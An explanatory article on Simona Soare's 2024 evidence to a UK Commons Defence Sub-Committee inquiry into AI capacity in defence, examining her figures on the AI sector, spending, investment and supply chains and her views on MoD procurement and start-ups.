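# Simona Soare's evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee on AI in UK defence

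## The inquiry, the hearing and the witness

Simona Soare studies defence innovation, which is how armed forces find, buy and use new technology. On 20 February 2024, when she was a senior lecturer at Lancaster University, she answered questions from Members of Parliament on a Sub-Committee of the House of Commons Defence Committee about whether the United Kingdom can develop and adopt artificial intelligence (AI) for military purposes. The inquiry ended eleven months later with the Defence Committee's report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), which drew partly on her answers to describe the country's AI companies.

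The Defence Committee is a cross-party group of MPs whom the House appoints to examine the spending, administration and policy of the Ministry of Defence (MoD), the department that runs the armed forces and buys their equipment. For each inquiry, the Committee announces a subject and invites people with relevant knowledge to send in documents, which it publishes as written evidence. It also questions a smaller number of people at public hearings. Their answers are oral evidence, which Parliament publishes as a transcript with numbered questions (Q1, Q2 and so on). Anyone may submit a document, but the committee chooses whom to hear in person, according to UK Parliament's *Give evidence to a select committee*. This choice can affect the final report, because Geddes (2023), in *Good Evidence*, found that committees usually prefer oral evidence as a source for their reports, even where written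 submissions have identified the main issues.

### What the inquiry asked

The Committee set up the Sub-Committee on 14 December 2023, with Emma Lewell-Buck, the Labour MP for South Shields, in the chair. Eighteen months had passed since the MoD published its Defence AI Strategy, and Lewell-Buck said that the Sub-Committee would ask whether the department was turning ambition into action. The terms of reference, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence Committee launch Sub-Committee on AI in Defence* (2023), consist of five questions:

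- How clearly has the MoD set out its priorities for AI capacity and expertise, and can it deliver them?
- What strengths does UK industry have in AI with defence applications?
- How can the Government build up that expertise in domestic engineering and software companies?
- What can it do to help UK AI companies into defence supply chains, at home and abroad?
- How can it champion the UK AI sector in Pillar 2 of AUKUS, the advanced-technology part of the security partnership between Australia, the UK and the United States?

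These are questions about industry and administration. The Sub-Committee did not invite evidence on the ethics and legality of AI weapons because it had agreed not to duplicate the work of the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems, which had reported on 1 December 2023, less than a fortnight before the launch. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the peers' main demand was that ministers put their promised "ambitious, safe and responsible" approach into practice and win public confidence for it, especially on autonomous weapons.

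Some MPs were uneasy about the division of labour. When Lewell-Buck presented the finished report to the Commons, James Cartlidge, who had been the minister for defence procurement during the inquiry, urged the Committee not to ignore the ethical questions. Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025) records his worry that new definitions of autonomy might restrict British forces. Richard Foord, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether anyone would bring the two reports together. Soare leads research at Lancaster on AI safety and on how humans and AI systems work in teams, but the transcript contains almost nothing from her on either subject. The inquiry's narrow remit meant that nobody asked her about them.

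The Sub-Committee held three hearings. It heard Soare and two other outside experts on 20 February 2024, then executives from five companies (Lockheed Martin UK, Leonardo UK, Anduril, Faculty AI and Palantir) on 27 February. On 19 March it questioned Cartlidge and two senior figures from the MoD, in what Lewell-Buck called its final session on the subject. The July 2024 general election came before the Sub-Committee could report, so a new Defence Committee had to write up the evidence, although its membership was largely new and most members had not heard it.

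### The Defence AI Strategy

Much of the questioning concerned the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022. In it the MoD said it aimed to be the world's most effective, efficient, trusted and influential defence organisation "for our size", and set itself four objectives. The first was to become "AI ready" by training leaders and staff, recruiting specialists, settling policy problems and modernising its data and computing. The others were to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the UK's defence and security AI "ecosystem" (the companies and universities on which it would depend), and to shape the development of AI worldwide in ways that favour security and democratic values.

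The inquiry started from the objective on the ecosystem, which set out the MoD's promises to industry. The MoD promised to send companies a "demand signal", a clear statement of what it needs and will pay for, so that civilian firms would put their own money into research useful to defence. It also promised simpler access to its data and more opportunities for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which include most start-ups.

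The MoD wrote that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", and it presented this as a choice. Head Office sets policy and capability targets, individual parts of the organisation pursue the forms of AI most relevant to them, and Strategic Command handles integration across land, sea, air, space and cyber operations. Two specialist bodies jointly keep the effort coherent. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets the policy frameworks, and the Defence AI Centre is the focal point for research and technical questions. The arrangement is defensible, because a tool for scheduling maintenance has little in common with one for finding mines, and the people who will use each are best placed to specify it. But it leaves outsiders such as MPs and start-ups with no obvious person to hold to account or contact.

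A separate implementation plan was to set out how the MoD would put the Strategy into practice. The MoD had not published it by the time of the hearing, so outside experts had to judge the policy largely from its stated intentions.

### Soare's background

Soare came to Lancaster from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, where she was a research fellow for defence and military analysis. Before that she worked at the European Union's security research institute and advised a vice-president of the European Parliament. *Dr Simona Soare*, a biography on the website of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), another London think tank, also lists a post as defence analyst with "the Ministry of Defence", without naming the country.

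Parliament's records are inconsistent about Soare's academic title. The transcript, the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Formal Minutes of the Defence Sub-Committee in Session 2023−24* (2024) and the witness list at the back of the Committee's report all have "Senior Lecturer", but the body of the report has "Professor of Innovation, Technology and Strategy". Lancaster University's staff page, *Dr Simona Soare*, which lists a project that started in January 2025, also has "Senior Lecturer". RUSI now describes her as Professor of Strategy and Technology, which suggests a later promotion. At the hearing she introduced herself as a senior lecturer in strategy and technology, and that is the title to use for February 2024.

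She also told the MPs that she had been proposing a new way of thinking about military power, "software-defined defence". Soare, Singh and Nouwens (2023) argue in *Software-defined Defence*, an IISS report, that armed forces should design and buy their capabilities around software and shared data, instead of treating software as an accessory to a tank or an aircraft, so that they can recombine sensors, weapons and applications across a network. Their main reason is speed, because major upgrades to military equipment usually come 12 to 16 years after it enters service, while some of the newer British and American digital programmes could produce software updates every two weeks.

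Six months later, in *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU*, Soare (2023) added that armed forces need labelled, secure and shareable data, and networks to carry it, before they can make much use of AI. She estimated that European defence establishments take a decade or more to plan and deliver such projects, and blamed slow procurement for much of that time. Her criticism of the MoD in 2024 therefore drew on several years of comparative work, but she also had a case to make, and MPs had reason to treat her evidence as advocacy as well as analysis. The same applies, on a smaller scale, to her request for government and MoD support for work on a "cyber corridor" in the north of England. She made it in the answer after her opening remarks, in which she had disclosed that Lancaster was investing in an initiative to support the corridor.

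Nor was this her first appearance before a parliamentary committee on the subject. On 20 July 2022, when the Strategy was five weeks old, she gave evidence to peers beside Kenneth Payne, then deputy head of Defence Studies at King's College London. Three of the points she made then, in the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2022), came back in 2024:

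- **Measuring progress.** She told the peers that she could see no clear metrics in the Strategy, and hoped that the implementation plan would supply milestones for committees like theirs to use. Nineteen months later she told MPs that the metrics were still missing and the plan was not public.
- **Private money.** She held up the US Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon body that contracts with technology companies, as a model for drawing on private investment, though the sum she attached to each $1 billion of public contracts rose from $20 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in 2024.
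- **Barriers to start-ups.** In 2022 she contrasted British procedures with American ones, where application forms ran to five to seven pages and awards took weeks, and pointed out what the difference means for a company with five employees. In 2024 she reported that small firms still found the MoD a very difficult customer.

Her tone was more patient in 2022. She thought the Government was better prepared for new technology than it had been four years earlier, and advised the peers to keep their expectations modest because the Strategy's early results would come mostly in back-office work, logistics and maintenance.

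Payne, who also spoke in that session, went on to serve as specialist adviser to the Commons inquiry. He told the peers that the Strategy and the defence papers before it had "a lot of aspiration but not a lot of detail", and that in their place he would want to drill into the detail. The Sub-Committee set out to do much the same. There is nothing improper in this, and Payne declared his interests. But where the Committee's report agrees with Soare, the agreement is slightly weaker as independent confirmation, because Payne and Soare had voiced similar doubts in the same session before the inquiry began.

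### The hearing of 20 February 2024

Nine MPs attended, and the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) runs to 36 numbered questions. Lewell-Buck remarked at the end that the Committee had never looked at AI before. Three witnesses appeared together:

- Soare spoke as an academic who had compared how European and American armed forces adopt new technology.
- James Black, assistant director of the defence and security research group at RAND Europe, a non-profit institute that does research for the MoD and allied governments, thought that the UK had real strengths and doubted whether the department would follow through on its plans.
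- Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal and senior fellow at the think tank Policy Exchange, had run joint force development until two years earlier; he said that he left the MoD frustrated, and that he recognised whole paragraphs of the Strategy from papers he and his colleagues had written in 2018.

The MPs were unlikely to hear a defence of the MoD from this panel, and they did not hear one until Cartlidge appeared a month later. The witnesses mostly built on one another's answers, and their disagreements were over remedies. Stringer, for instance, doubted that rewriting strategies could ever keep pace with the technology, while Soare expected the existing strategy to need updating eventually but wanted the MoD to concentrate on carrying it out first.

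Soare spoke in response to 17 of the 36 questions, including the invitation to introduce herself. Less than halfway through, Lewell-Buck asked for brief answers because many members would have to leave at about a quarter to one, and some later answers are short. Black answered the last question, on AUKUS, and Soare added nothing, so she gave the inquiry no view on the fifth of its terms of reference.

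The Committee published 22 written submissions, from arms manufacturers, AI companies, academics, trade bodies and the MoD, but none from Soare. RAND Europe sent one, so readers can check Black's spoken remarks against a document his institute prepared. Soare's evidence is only in the transcript. She gave her numbers aloud, without footnotes or an explanation of the method behind them, so anyone who wants to check them has to look for the likely source elsewhere.

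Soare gave the MPs figures on AI companies, defence spending and supply chains, including at least one estimate that she and her team had put together. She also reported what small companies and government agencies, in the UK and elsewhere in Europe, had told her during her research. Finally, she interpreted the Defence AI Strategy from its published text, making clear that she was "not privy" to the implementation plan.

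## The figures she gave on companies, spending and supply chains

Soare gave most of her figures in answer to five questions: Q2 on the AI sector, Q15 on spending, Q23 on private investment, and Q27 and Q29 on infrastructure and supply chains. She credited the main spending estimate to her own team and two of the supply-chain figures to American and European studies. She named no source for the rest, although some are close to official statistics available at the time.

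### AI companies

In her answer to Q2, Soare told the MPs that the UK had "under 3,500" AI companies. She said that 75% to 80% of them were small enterprises or start-ups, that 80% were in the south and south-east, and that only "about one in five or six" start-ups lasted more than four years.

Her total was right on the evidence then available. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study*, published in March 2023, had identified 3,170 companies. Another possible source is a database kept by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. *Code, Capital, and Clusters*, a Cambridge study of the sector (Ashraf, Coyle and Debnath, 2026), reports that the database lists 3,280 AI organisations, but that total includes universities and business incubators.

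The Committee's report gives a higher number, 3,713, and cites the March 2023 study in a footnote, but the number comes from the next edition, *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* (2024), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Soare could not have used that edition, because DSIT commissioned the research in the month of the hearing and published it eight months later. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) put the total at 5,862.

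| | Soare, February 2024 | DSIT, 2023 data | UK government, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | under 3,500 | 3,713 | 5,862 |
| Small companies | 75–80% ("small enterprises and start-ups") | 86% (fewer than 50 employees) | 85% (fewer than 50 employees) |
| Companies in the south | 80% ("south and south-east") | 75% (registered offices in London, the South East and the East of England) | about 75% (same regions) |

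Part of the 2024 jump comes from established companies that had begun to sell AI services or describe their products as AI. The series has since moved to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) and now runs to 2025, so 5,862 is no longer the latest count.

Soare slightly understated the share of small firms and slightly overstated the concentration in the south. Her remark that there was "nothing much outside" it was an exaggeration, since about a quarter of companies had their registered offices elsewhere. By 2024 the North West, Yorkshire and the Humber, the Midlands and Wales each had at least twice as many AI companies as in 2022. The study does not list the North East among these regions, although Soare had hoped that a digital industry would develop around Newcastle with support from the Government and the MoD.

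The survival figure is much harder to support. It implies that at least 80% of AI start-ups close within about four years. The Office for National Statistics, which tracks businesses registered for VAT or payroll tax, reported in *Business demography, UK: 2024* (2025) that 38.4% of those born in 2019 were still active five years later. At least that share must have lasted four years, despite the pandemic. AI companies might do worse than the average business, but in 2024 the death rate in information and communication, which includes software firms, was 9.8%, the same as in the whole economy. The overall rate fell again in 2025, to 9.4%, the lowest since 2006, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Active business count returns above 2019 level after two years of decline*.

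Ashraf and colleagues come closer to a direct test, because they assembled records of 4,392 UK AI companies and universities from 2000 to 2024. About 2,770 of these had registered before 2020. At Soare's survival rate of one in five, more than 2,200 of them would have closed by the end of 2024, but the researchers recorded only 478 dissolutions in the entire dataset. They probably missed some failures, because they started from a catalogue of known organisations and added others by searching the web, and a start-up that folded early may not appear in either. But there would have to be about three missing firms for every recorded one to bring survival down to Soare's rate.

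There is some evidence of high turnover. Of the 3,170 companies in the first government study, only 2,116 were still in the dataset two years later. But companies can drop out without failing, for example through a takeover or a change of business, and the researchers had also tightened their criteria. Soare may have meant a narrower group, such as start-ups that depend on outside investors. For UK AI start-ups in general, "one in five or six" is probably far too low.

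Soare used the figure in an argument about military supply. She said there was "no particular separate defence AI ecosystem", because AI is a general-purpose technology and private companies develop most of it, so the MoD would depend on the health of the civilian sector. If that sector consisted largely of young firms that soon closed, it would provide what she called "a very thin layer of resilience", because few firms could take on more work when the armed forces suddenly needed it.

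The first part of the argument is reasonable, provided it doesn't mean that the UK has no specialist companies. The Committee's report names several, including Adarga, Helsing and Anduril. But these companies compete with civilian ones for engineers, and many civilian products have military uses. According to the report, 33% of UK AI firms work on computer vision and image processing and 29% on autonomous systems, both of which RAND Europe considered highly relevant to defence. Nobody knows how many of these firms sell to the armed forces.

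Other evidence supports the conclusion about resilience without the survival figure. In 2024, companies with fewer than ten employees made up 70% of the sector and earned 2% of its revenue, while large companies made up 5% and earned 85%. Investors told UK government researchers that Britain was good at starting AI companies but short of the capital to expand them. A sector like this could struggle to fill a large military order even if most of its start-ups survived.

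### Public spending on defence AI

Soare presented public funding as one of the UK's strengths. She put British investment in defence AI at nearly £1 billion, twice what France or Germany invested (Q2). Later she gave a total of £4.5 billion for digital capabilities, of which "almost £1 billion" was for AI (Q15). On those figures, AI accounts for about 22% of the digital budget.

She described her method only in outline. Some of her data came from the Government, including the Treasury, and some were estimates based on the number of AI programmes at the MoD (Q14). The total depends heavily on what counts as an AI programme. If the MoD spent £200 million on a surveillance system, including £10 million on software to sort the images, an analyst could reasonably count either sum. Soare did not tell the MPs which approach her team had taken, or whether the £1 billion was a yearly amount or the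 value of programmes lasting several years. The comparison with France and Germany is even less certain, because it holds only if her team applied the same definition in all three countries.

In other evidence to the inquiry, the engineering and defence contractor KBR and Frazer-Nash Consultancy valued the UK's military AI sector at about £285 million in 2023. They expected it to reach £1.2 billion by 2028, which would require growth of about 33% a year. Soare's figure is about three and a half times their 2023 estimate.

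The two estimates may measure different things. The value of a sector or market usually means what companies earn from selling a product. It would leave out the pay of the MoD's own data scientists, research in government laboratories and computing that serves many purposes, all of which an estimate of the department's investment could include. It might also include exports, which the MoD does not pay for. The Committee's report gives the KBR and Frazer-Nash total but not the method behind it, so the total can't be used to confirm or refute Soare's estimate. If both were meant to show how much the MoD pays companies for AI each year, at least one would have to be wrong.

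Stringer also gave a figure of £1 billion, unrelated to Soare's, for the MoD's annual spending on experimentation of every kind (Q17). He said £800 million of it went through the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and £200 million through his own former organisation. He complained that nobody tracked this spending, and that the department kept better records of travel and subsistence. If he was right, anyone outside the MoD trying to calculate its spending on AI would have poor data to work with.

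Soare also qualified her headline figure. She said much of the digital budget went on maintaining and upgrading existing systems, whereas a country such as Estonia, which was building its capacity more recently, could spend more of its money on new capabilities. She gave no percentage for upkeep. Her point, which does not depend on the exact total, was that MPs should look at what the money bought before asking for more. Black was more sceptical about the scale of the effort. He thought AI spending in most countries, including the UK, was still largely confined to innovation budgets and was not part of departments' mainstream activity. That is hard to reconcile with AI making up more than a fifth of all digital spending, unless Soare was counting AI components inside much larger programmes.

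### Private investment

Soare compared the United States and Europe on private capital leverage, the private investment that each pound or dollar of government money attracts. At Q23 she said that the United States drew "about $30 billion" of private capital into "whatever programme worth at least $1 billion" it ran through the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon body that she had already recommended to the House of Lords. In the UK and the rest of Europe, she said, each billion spent on developing defence capabilities attracted about 300 million "at best".

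Taken literally, this means $30 of private money for each public dollar in America and 30p for each public pound in Britain, a hundredfold difference. Her wording could also mean that every programme of that size attracts $30 billion, or that all the companies with contracts from the unit had together raised $30 billion, against public contracts worth about $1 billion in total. The second of these is more plausible, because few single defence programmes could absorb so much venture capital, but she did not say which she meant and nobody asked. The Defense Innovation Unit's own accounts might settle it.

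Even on the second reading, the ratio would not show that public money had caused the private investment. A company might raise $2 billion to build software for banks and then win a $10 million contract from the Pentagon. An official who counted all the capital behind that company could report $200 of private money for each public dollar, even though the investors had committed their money before the Pentagon was involved. Measuring the contract's effect would require knowing how much less the company would have raised without it.

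The two figures in the comparison may also cover different things. The Defense Innovation Unit deals largely with technology firms that already have private backers. Soare's European figure covered spending on "defence development, capability development", which could include warships and aircraft that venture capitalists would never fund. A fairer comparison would be between the American unit and British schemes that give contracts to start-ups. The gap might still be large, but the hundredfold figure is not a reliable measure of it.

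In support of Soare's general point, Stringer said small companies had told him that if they could tell investors they were working with the MoD, they would raise another five pounds for every pound the department put in. That is nearly 17 times the ratio Soare gave for the UK and Europe, and a sixth of the one she gave for the US. But this was an untested forecast by companies that wanted the MoD's business. Stringer said someone had put the idea to senior people a couple of years earlier and it "went nowhere".

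In the same answer, Soare said that the return on government investment in digital research and development was "very optimistically" about 0.5%, which she considered unsustainable. She did not say what kind of return she meant, such as profit to the Treasury, growth in the wider economy or savings to the MoD. She also did not specify the period or which governments she was describing. Without those details, the figure cannot be used to judge whether the research is worth its cost.

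She also described a "steady rise" in AI investment, with the total, she said, doubling every few months in the United States and every couple of years in the UK. According to the UK government's 2024 study, however, equity investment in companies whose main business is AI fell from £2.4 billion in 2022 to £1.5 billion in 2023, the year before she spoke. It recovered to £2.9 billion in 2024, only about a fifth higher than in 2022.

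Growth since then has been much faster than she suggested. IT Brief UK's *UK tech sector valued at GBP £1.6 trillion, report finds* (2026) reports that Tech Nation, an organisation that supports UK technology companies, counted more than $11 billion of venture capital for AI companies in the first half of 2026, the highest half-year total on record. The two sources may define AI companies and investment differently, but investment has clearly grown. Soare was right that the MoD could draw on a large and growing pool of private money. It is less clear how much of this money reaches defence. Mikolaj Firlej of the University of Surrey told the inquiry in writing that the UK's defence AI sector was "underinvested", with only a few smaller venture funds active in it.

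### Infrastructure and supply chains

Asked whether the UK had the computing power and data for advanced AI (Q27), Soare said infrastructure and semiconductors had been a weakness by international standards, and the Government knew it. She estimated that 30% to 40% of the country's AI companies worked on infrastructure or related work, but said they relied heavily on outsiders for essential inputs. Chips need rare earths and other critical minerals, for which the UK depends on other countries, some potentially hostile.

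Soare's estimate of 30% to 40% is plausible only if infrastructure includes companies that sell services on top of other firms' data centres and chips. The UK government's researchers labelled each company in their 2024 dataset with the technologies it developed or used. They labelled 14% with cloud AI services, 8% with AI on local devices, 6% with training infrastructure, 6% with computing platforms and 4% with AI hardware. These add up to 38%, within Soare's range, but a company can have several labels, so the true share could be as low as 14%. The researchers also identified "strategic" infrastructure providers, which made up less than 1% of the companies whose main business is AI.

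The same study supports her concern about dependence, but the companies interviewed for it worried about a different part of the supply chain. They mentioned foreign technology, particularly cloud computing and large language models. The strategic providers in the UK market include Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are all American. Soare was mainly concerned with physical materials and with China. Relying on an ally's cloud services carries different risks from relying on a rival's minerals, and a policy that reduced one dependence might not reduce the other. The interviewees also doubted that the UK could afford to develop fully sovereign AI.

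Black similarly told the hearing that it would be unrealistic for the UK to reproduce the whole supply chain at home, and suggested sharing the work with trusted allies. Soare replied that existing supply chains were very concentrated, "and not with our allies" (Q29). She cited research sponsored by the US Department of Defense, which she thought was by Govini, an American data-analysis company. She said it had found that China and Chinese actors had "infiltrated" potentially about 80% of the second and third levels of American defence supply chains, meaning the companies that supply the large contractors' suppliers. She added that European Commission studies had found "100% dependencies" on China for key elements of the EU's critical defence supply chains.

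Both figures sound more precise than they are. She hedged the American one with "potentially" and "about", and said "if I am not mistaken" about its author. "Infiltrated" could mean that 80% of the lower-level suppliers are Chinese, or that 80% of supply chains contain at least one Chinese supplier, which would be a much weaker finding. If only 1% of suppliers were Chinese and a weapons programme used 200 suppliers, chosen independently, the chance that at least one was Chinese would be about 87%. Whether that was dangerous would depend on what the supplier made and how quickly the contractor could replace it.

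The European figure also needs careful interpretation, because a country can buy all of one refined metal from China and still get most of its other materials elsewhere. Such a dependency can stop production if the metal has no substitute, which was Soare's point about a "smart adversary" who knows where to apply pressure. But it does not mean that China controls the whole supply chain, and Soare did not name the materials involved.

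Soare acknowledged that neither figure was about the UK. She was not aware of any comparable British study and said that one would help to identify the "single points of failure". Black had explained earlier that the MoD might not know where these were because, over several decades, it had passed the management of supply chains to its large contractors, and the lower levels had become harder for the Government to see (Q3).

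## What she said about strategy, procurement, industry and skills

Readers can check Soare's criticisms of the Defence AI Strategy against its text. Her evidence on procurement, industry and skills is harder to verify, because she did not name the companies and government agencies it came from or tell the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee how many there were. But at the two later hearings, company executives and then the minister and his officials discussed many of the same issues.

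### The Strategy and its measures

The MPs asked whether the Strategy, then 20 months old, urgently needed a refresh. Soare first wanted to know how far the MoD had got in carrying it out, which outsiders could not tell without seeing the implementation plan (Q11). She said the Americans had updated their own strategy based on what they had achieved.

To support his doubts about new strategies, Stringer said an AI expert had told him in May 2023 that the cost of training a model had fallen from $10 million to $1,000 since January, and two weeks later had put it at $600. The last figure was probably for adapting an existing model, which is far cheaper than building one, so the fall was less dramatic than it sounds. Stringer concluded that the MoD should change how it bought and developed products instead of writing more documents. Black, whose view was closer to Soare's, feared that a new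 strategy would set off another round of new teams and senior appointments before the last round had produced results.

None of them mentioned that the Ministry of Defence had already promised in the Strategy to refresh it after two years, which meant June 2024, four months after the hearing.

As in 2022, Soare's main complaint about the Strategy's text was that it lacked clear measures of success. She said the only milestones were bureaucratic, such as having an implementation plan or a set of readiness guidelines "one year on" (Q12). The Strategy does not contain those milestones in that form. The nearest equivalents are a six-month deadline for each part of the organisation to respond formally and an annual stocktake by a senior board, both of which are as bureaucratic as she suggested.

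But she overlooked some firmer commitments. The MoD had also promised secure cloud computing for Secret data by the end of 2022 and for more sensitive data by the end of 2024. Paul Lincoln, the MoD's second most senior civil servant, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee on 19 March that a Secret cloud on the department's own premises had been running since early 2023. He added that the MoD had too many separate Secret clouds and was still looking for a commercial provider. So anyone could see that the first target was met slightly late and that the work was incomplete. More targets like these would have partly met Soare's objection, though a cloud is only a means to a military capability.

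To separate good measures from poor ones, Black distinguished inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. For software that predicts when helicopters will break down, the money is an input, the engineers' work is an activity and the finished program is an output. The outcome is that more helicopters can fly. Black said the MoD was used to measuring the first three but was much weaker at measuring outcomes. He also wanted checks to stop managers from hitting this year's targets by pushing problems into next year.

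Cartlidge gave a similar example when Lewell-Buck put the criticism to him in March. He said AI was helping to maintain Wildcat helicopters at the naval air base at Yeovilton, so that more of them were available. This is an outcome, but he gave no figure for it, and he said that capturing such results across the whole department was "not straightforward". Lincoln said the MoD had met 93% of the previous year's milestones in its digital strategy, which underpins much of its work on AI. But Soare and Black had objected to this sort of measure, since a department can complete nearly all its planned tasks without the armed forces being able to do anything new.

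### Readiness and leadership

Soare also criticised the goal itself. She said the Strategy promised an AI-ready force within ten years, and that a force "only AI-ready" by then would be far behind (Q26). The Strategy contains no such deadline. It refers to a national effort on AI that will "span the next decade", which may be where she got the figure. The MoD was working to a shorter timetable. Lincoln said the department had to set targets for AI readiness by 2025, and defined readiness as having people, processes, technology and data mature enough to take AI from specialists to general use.

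Her objection to the goal still holds despite the mistake about the date. By Lincoln's definition, an AI-ready force has finished preparing to use AI widely but has not yet done so. The MoD had acknowledged this in the Strategy, where it wrote of going further and becoming "AI pre-eminent", but it gave no date for this.

Nobody at the later hearings said the MoD was ready. Simon Harwood, chief technology officer of the defence company Leonardo UK, told the Defence Sub-Committee on 27 February that if readiness were a marathon, the UK would be "a good amateur". Cartlidge said the ministry was using AI in several important areas but had not reached the highest level of preparedness in all of them.

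Soare thought senior leaders had to set the level of ambition. They should ask each command how many real AI projects it was running, how flexible the funding was and how close the projects were to producing something usable, but they did not need to be software engineers (Q13). The MoD had said in the Strategy that all senior leaders must have a basic understanding of AI. By March 2024 it had put about 40 of them through a six-session digital course, with one session on AI.

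She wanted those leaders to treat time wasted in procurement as lost capability, and to worry about it more than about a failed purchase. This makes particular sense for software. If a program stays useful for two years before something better replaces it, a year spent negotiating the contract uses up half its value. The same delay uses up about 3% of the value of a ship that will be useful for 30 years. An adversary might also get the technology first. Black explained that officials tend to see it differently because someone who spends £100 million on a failure may lose their job, while nobody is blamed for an advantage that is lost gradually.

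Soare did not say how to tell wasted time from time well spent. A program that identifies targets needs more testing than one that schedules repairs, and a rule that treated all delay as waste would push the MoD to rush both.

### Buying from start-ups

Soare said that when her research team asked government agencies how they kept track of new technology companies, the usual answer was an Excel spreadsheet (Q4). An official who heard of a promising start-up would add it to the list, where it stayed until a suitable programme came along, perhaps months later. She said a start-up needs at least £25,000 a month to keep going, and if the MoD took five months to get in touch, the company would quite likely be out of business.

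At that rate the company would spend £125,000 while it waited. Whether this would ruin it depends on its savings and other income. With no other income, it would run out of money after four months if it had £100,000 in the bank, and after 20 months if it had £500,000. Soare was describing agencies across Europe, and she gave the five months as an illustration, not an average she had measured at the MoD.

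If anything, the example understates the problem, because a first call comes well before a contract. Stringer said a friend had expected to need two years to get the MoD to understand his company's work, but it had taken more than four. Neil Morphett, a chief engineer at Lockheed Martin UK, said that a new idea took about two years to reach users through an existing programme, and about five if the MoD had to create one. At £25,000 a month, those waits would cost £600,000 and £1.5 million. To survive that long without a defence contract, a start-up would need civilian customers or patient investors.

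The MoD did not dispute the general complaint. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of Strategic Command, said that none of the officials felt they were moving quickly enough for small companies. He and Cartlidge pointed to Commercial X, a team set up to buy digital technology faster. Cartlidge said that once a company has won a contract through Commercial X, the MoD can give it further work worth up to £50 million without repeating the full procurement process. Lincoln added that the Defence AI Centre was in contact with about 500 companies, roughly one for every seven AI companies in the UK by Soare's count.

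Suppliers spoke well of these changes. Phil Morris of Palantir, an American software company, agreed that Commercial X was more agile and less averse to risk, and Andrew van der Lem of Faculty AI, a British company, called his experience of the MoD "relatively positive". But both companies already worked with the MoD. Palantir had supplied it for 15 years, and Faculty had about 350 employees. The Sub-Committee did not question any start-up still waiting for a call, so it could not check Soare's example with the kind of company it described.

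### Accelerators and scaling

Small companies told Soare that they could not work out whom to approach at the MoD or what problems it wanted to solve (Q17). As a result, she said, a small British company was more likely to enter defence through an accelerator, a programme that gives young companies money, advice and introductions. The accelerators she meant were run by private investors or by primes, the large companies that contract directly with the MoD for major programmes, and offered openings more often than the MoD did.

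Unlike a start-up, a prime also has existing contracts, staff with security clearance and buildings approved for secret work. Sarah Atherton, a Conservative MP, raised evidence that secure facilities were too expensive for some small companies. Copinger-Symes replied that sharing them was possible and that the MoD already did so to some extent.

The Government's own accelerator, the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), spends about a fifth of its money on AI projects. Cartlidge had recently met 13 small Scottish companies, five of which had received DASA funding. But he acknowledged that the funding did not guarantee that the MoD would buy the result, and he wanted more of the projects to end in a purchase. A start-up can sometimes get its product into use more quickly through a prime that already has a contract.

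Lincoln's spending figures suggest how important this route is. In 2021–22 the MoD spent £1.52 billion directly with SMEs and about £4.2 billion with them through primes, so about 73% of this spending passed through a larger company. The figures fit Soare's account, though they cover every kind of defence supplier and include firms much bigger than the start-ups she had in mind.

She also criticised the MoD for concentrating on what she called vertical scaling when it bought technology, where a programme specifies a certain number of items or lines of code. AI, she said, needed horizontal scaling (Q20). She did not define either term, but the contrast seems to be between buying more of something for one user and spreading it among many. If the Navy had software that recognises vehicles in drone footage, for example, it could scale it vertically by buying more copies for its own drones. Horizontal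 scaling would mean that the Army and the Royal Air Force used it too, and that all three added their footage to the data that improves it.

This works only if the services choose systems that can exchange data, and Soare said that getting the services to agree was one of the main difficulties. Stringer had seen that they sometimes knew little of one another's work. When his staff used machine learning to map the MoD's experiments, they found that two friends, both senior officers in the same headquarters, were working on the same problem without realising it.

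Copinger-Symes accepted the aim but defended some of the separate activity. He said that soldiers and analysts with an urgent task are tempted to buy their own tools because it is quicker, and that useful software comes from putting them beside the programmers. The MoD was creating an Integration Design Authority to check that the resulting systems worked together. Soare's argument for horizontal scaling is strongest for things that every service needs, such as data standards and cloud computing, and weaker for specialised tools, where waiting for three services to agree could cause the delay she complained about.

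### Primes, small companies and the demand signal

Soare did not want the MoD to bypass the prime contractors. Jesse Norman, a Conservative MP, suggested that anyone who needed software to recognise objects would be mad to go to a prime instead of a 27-year-old at a small specialist company. She agreed that the small company was more likely to have the newest technology, but said it would still have to work as part of a larger system (Q8). She also said the MoD did not have the staff to deal with every start-up individually.

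She proposed making more use of existing partnerships. A small company might hire three of the best software engineers on the market, and a prime contractor or an accelerator would put in money and bring the company to the MoD's attention. She said the MoD should send a clear demand signal and let companies organise themselves in response. She agreed with Norman that the pharmaceutical industry was a good model, because small firms there do much of the inventing and established ones help bring the results into use.

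She applied the same thinking to the Global Combat Air Programme, the UK's project with Italy and Japan to develop a fighter aircraft. She said the Government could concentrate its money on hardware, which private investors find hard to support, and leave more of the software to them (Q23).

Company witnesses confirmed much of this a week later. Harwood said Leonardo was spending its AI money with smaller specialists, including some due to give evidence after him. But he said there had never been a strategy for the relationship between prime contractors and small companies, so these partnerships had developed without much direction from the MoD.

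The companies also found the demand signal weak, even though the MoD had promised one in the Strategy. Morphett thought the Strategy was clear and thorough, but he wanted a road map showing how AI would get from experiments into service. He said a current tender for equipment that would last 20 to 40 years might not mention AI at all. Morris said that Palantir's British partners felt the MoD did not share its problems with them, and that many projects got no further than a demonstration.

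Harwood praised the MoD's newly published playbook of possible uses for AI. It gave companies an idea of what interested the department, but an investor would also want to know how much the MoD intended to buy and when. The MoD may not have been able to say. Derek Twigg, a Labour MP, told the same hearing that a parliamentary answer he had received the day before showed that the department did not know what it was spending on AI.

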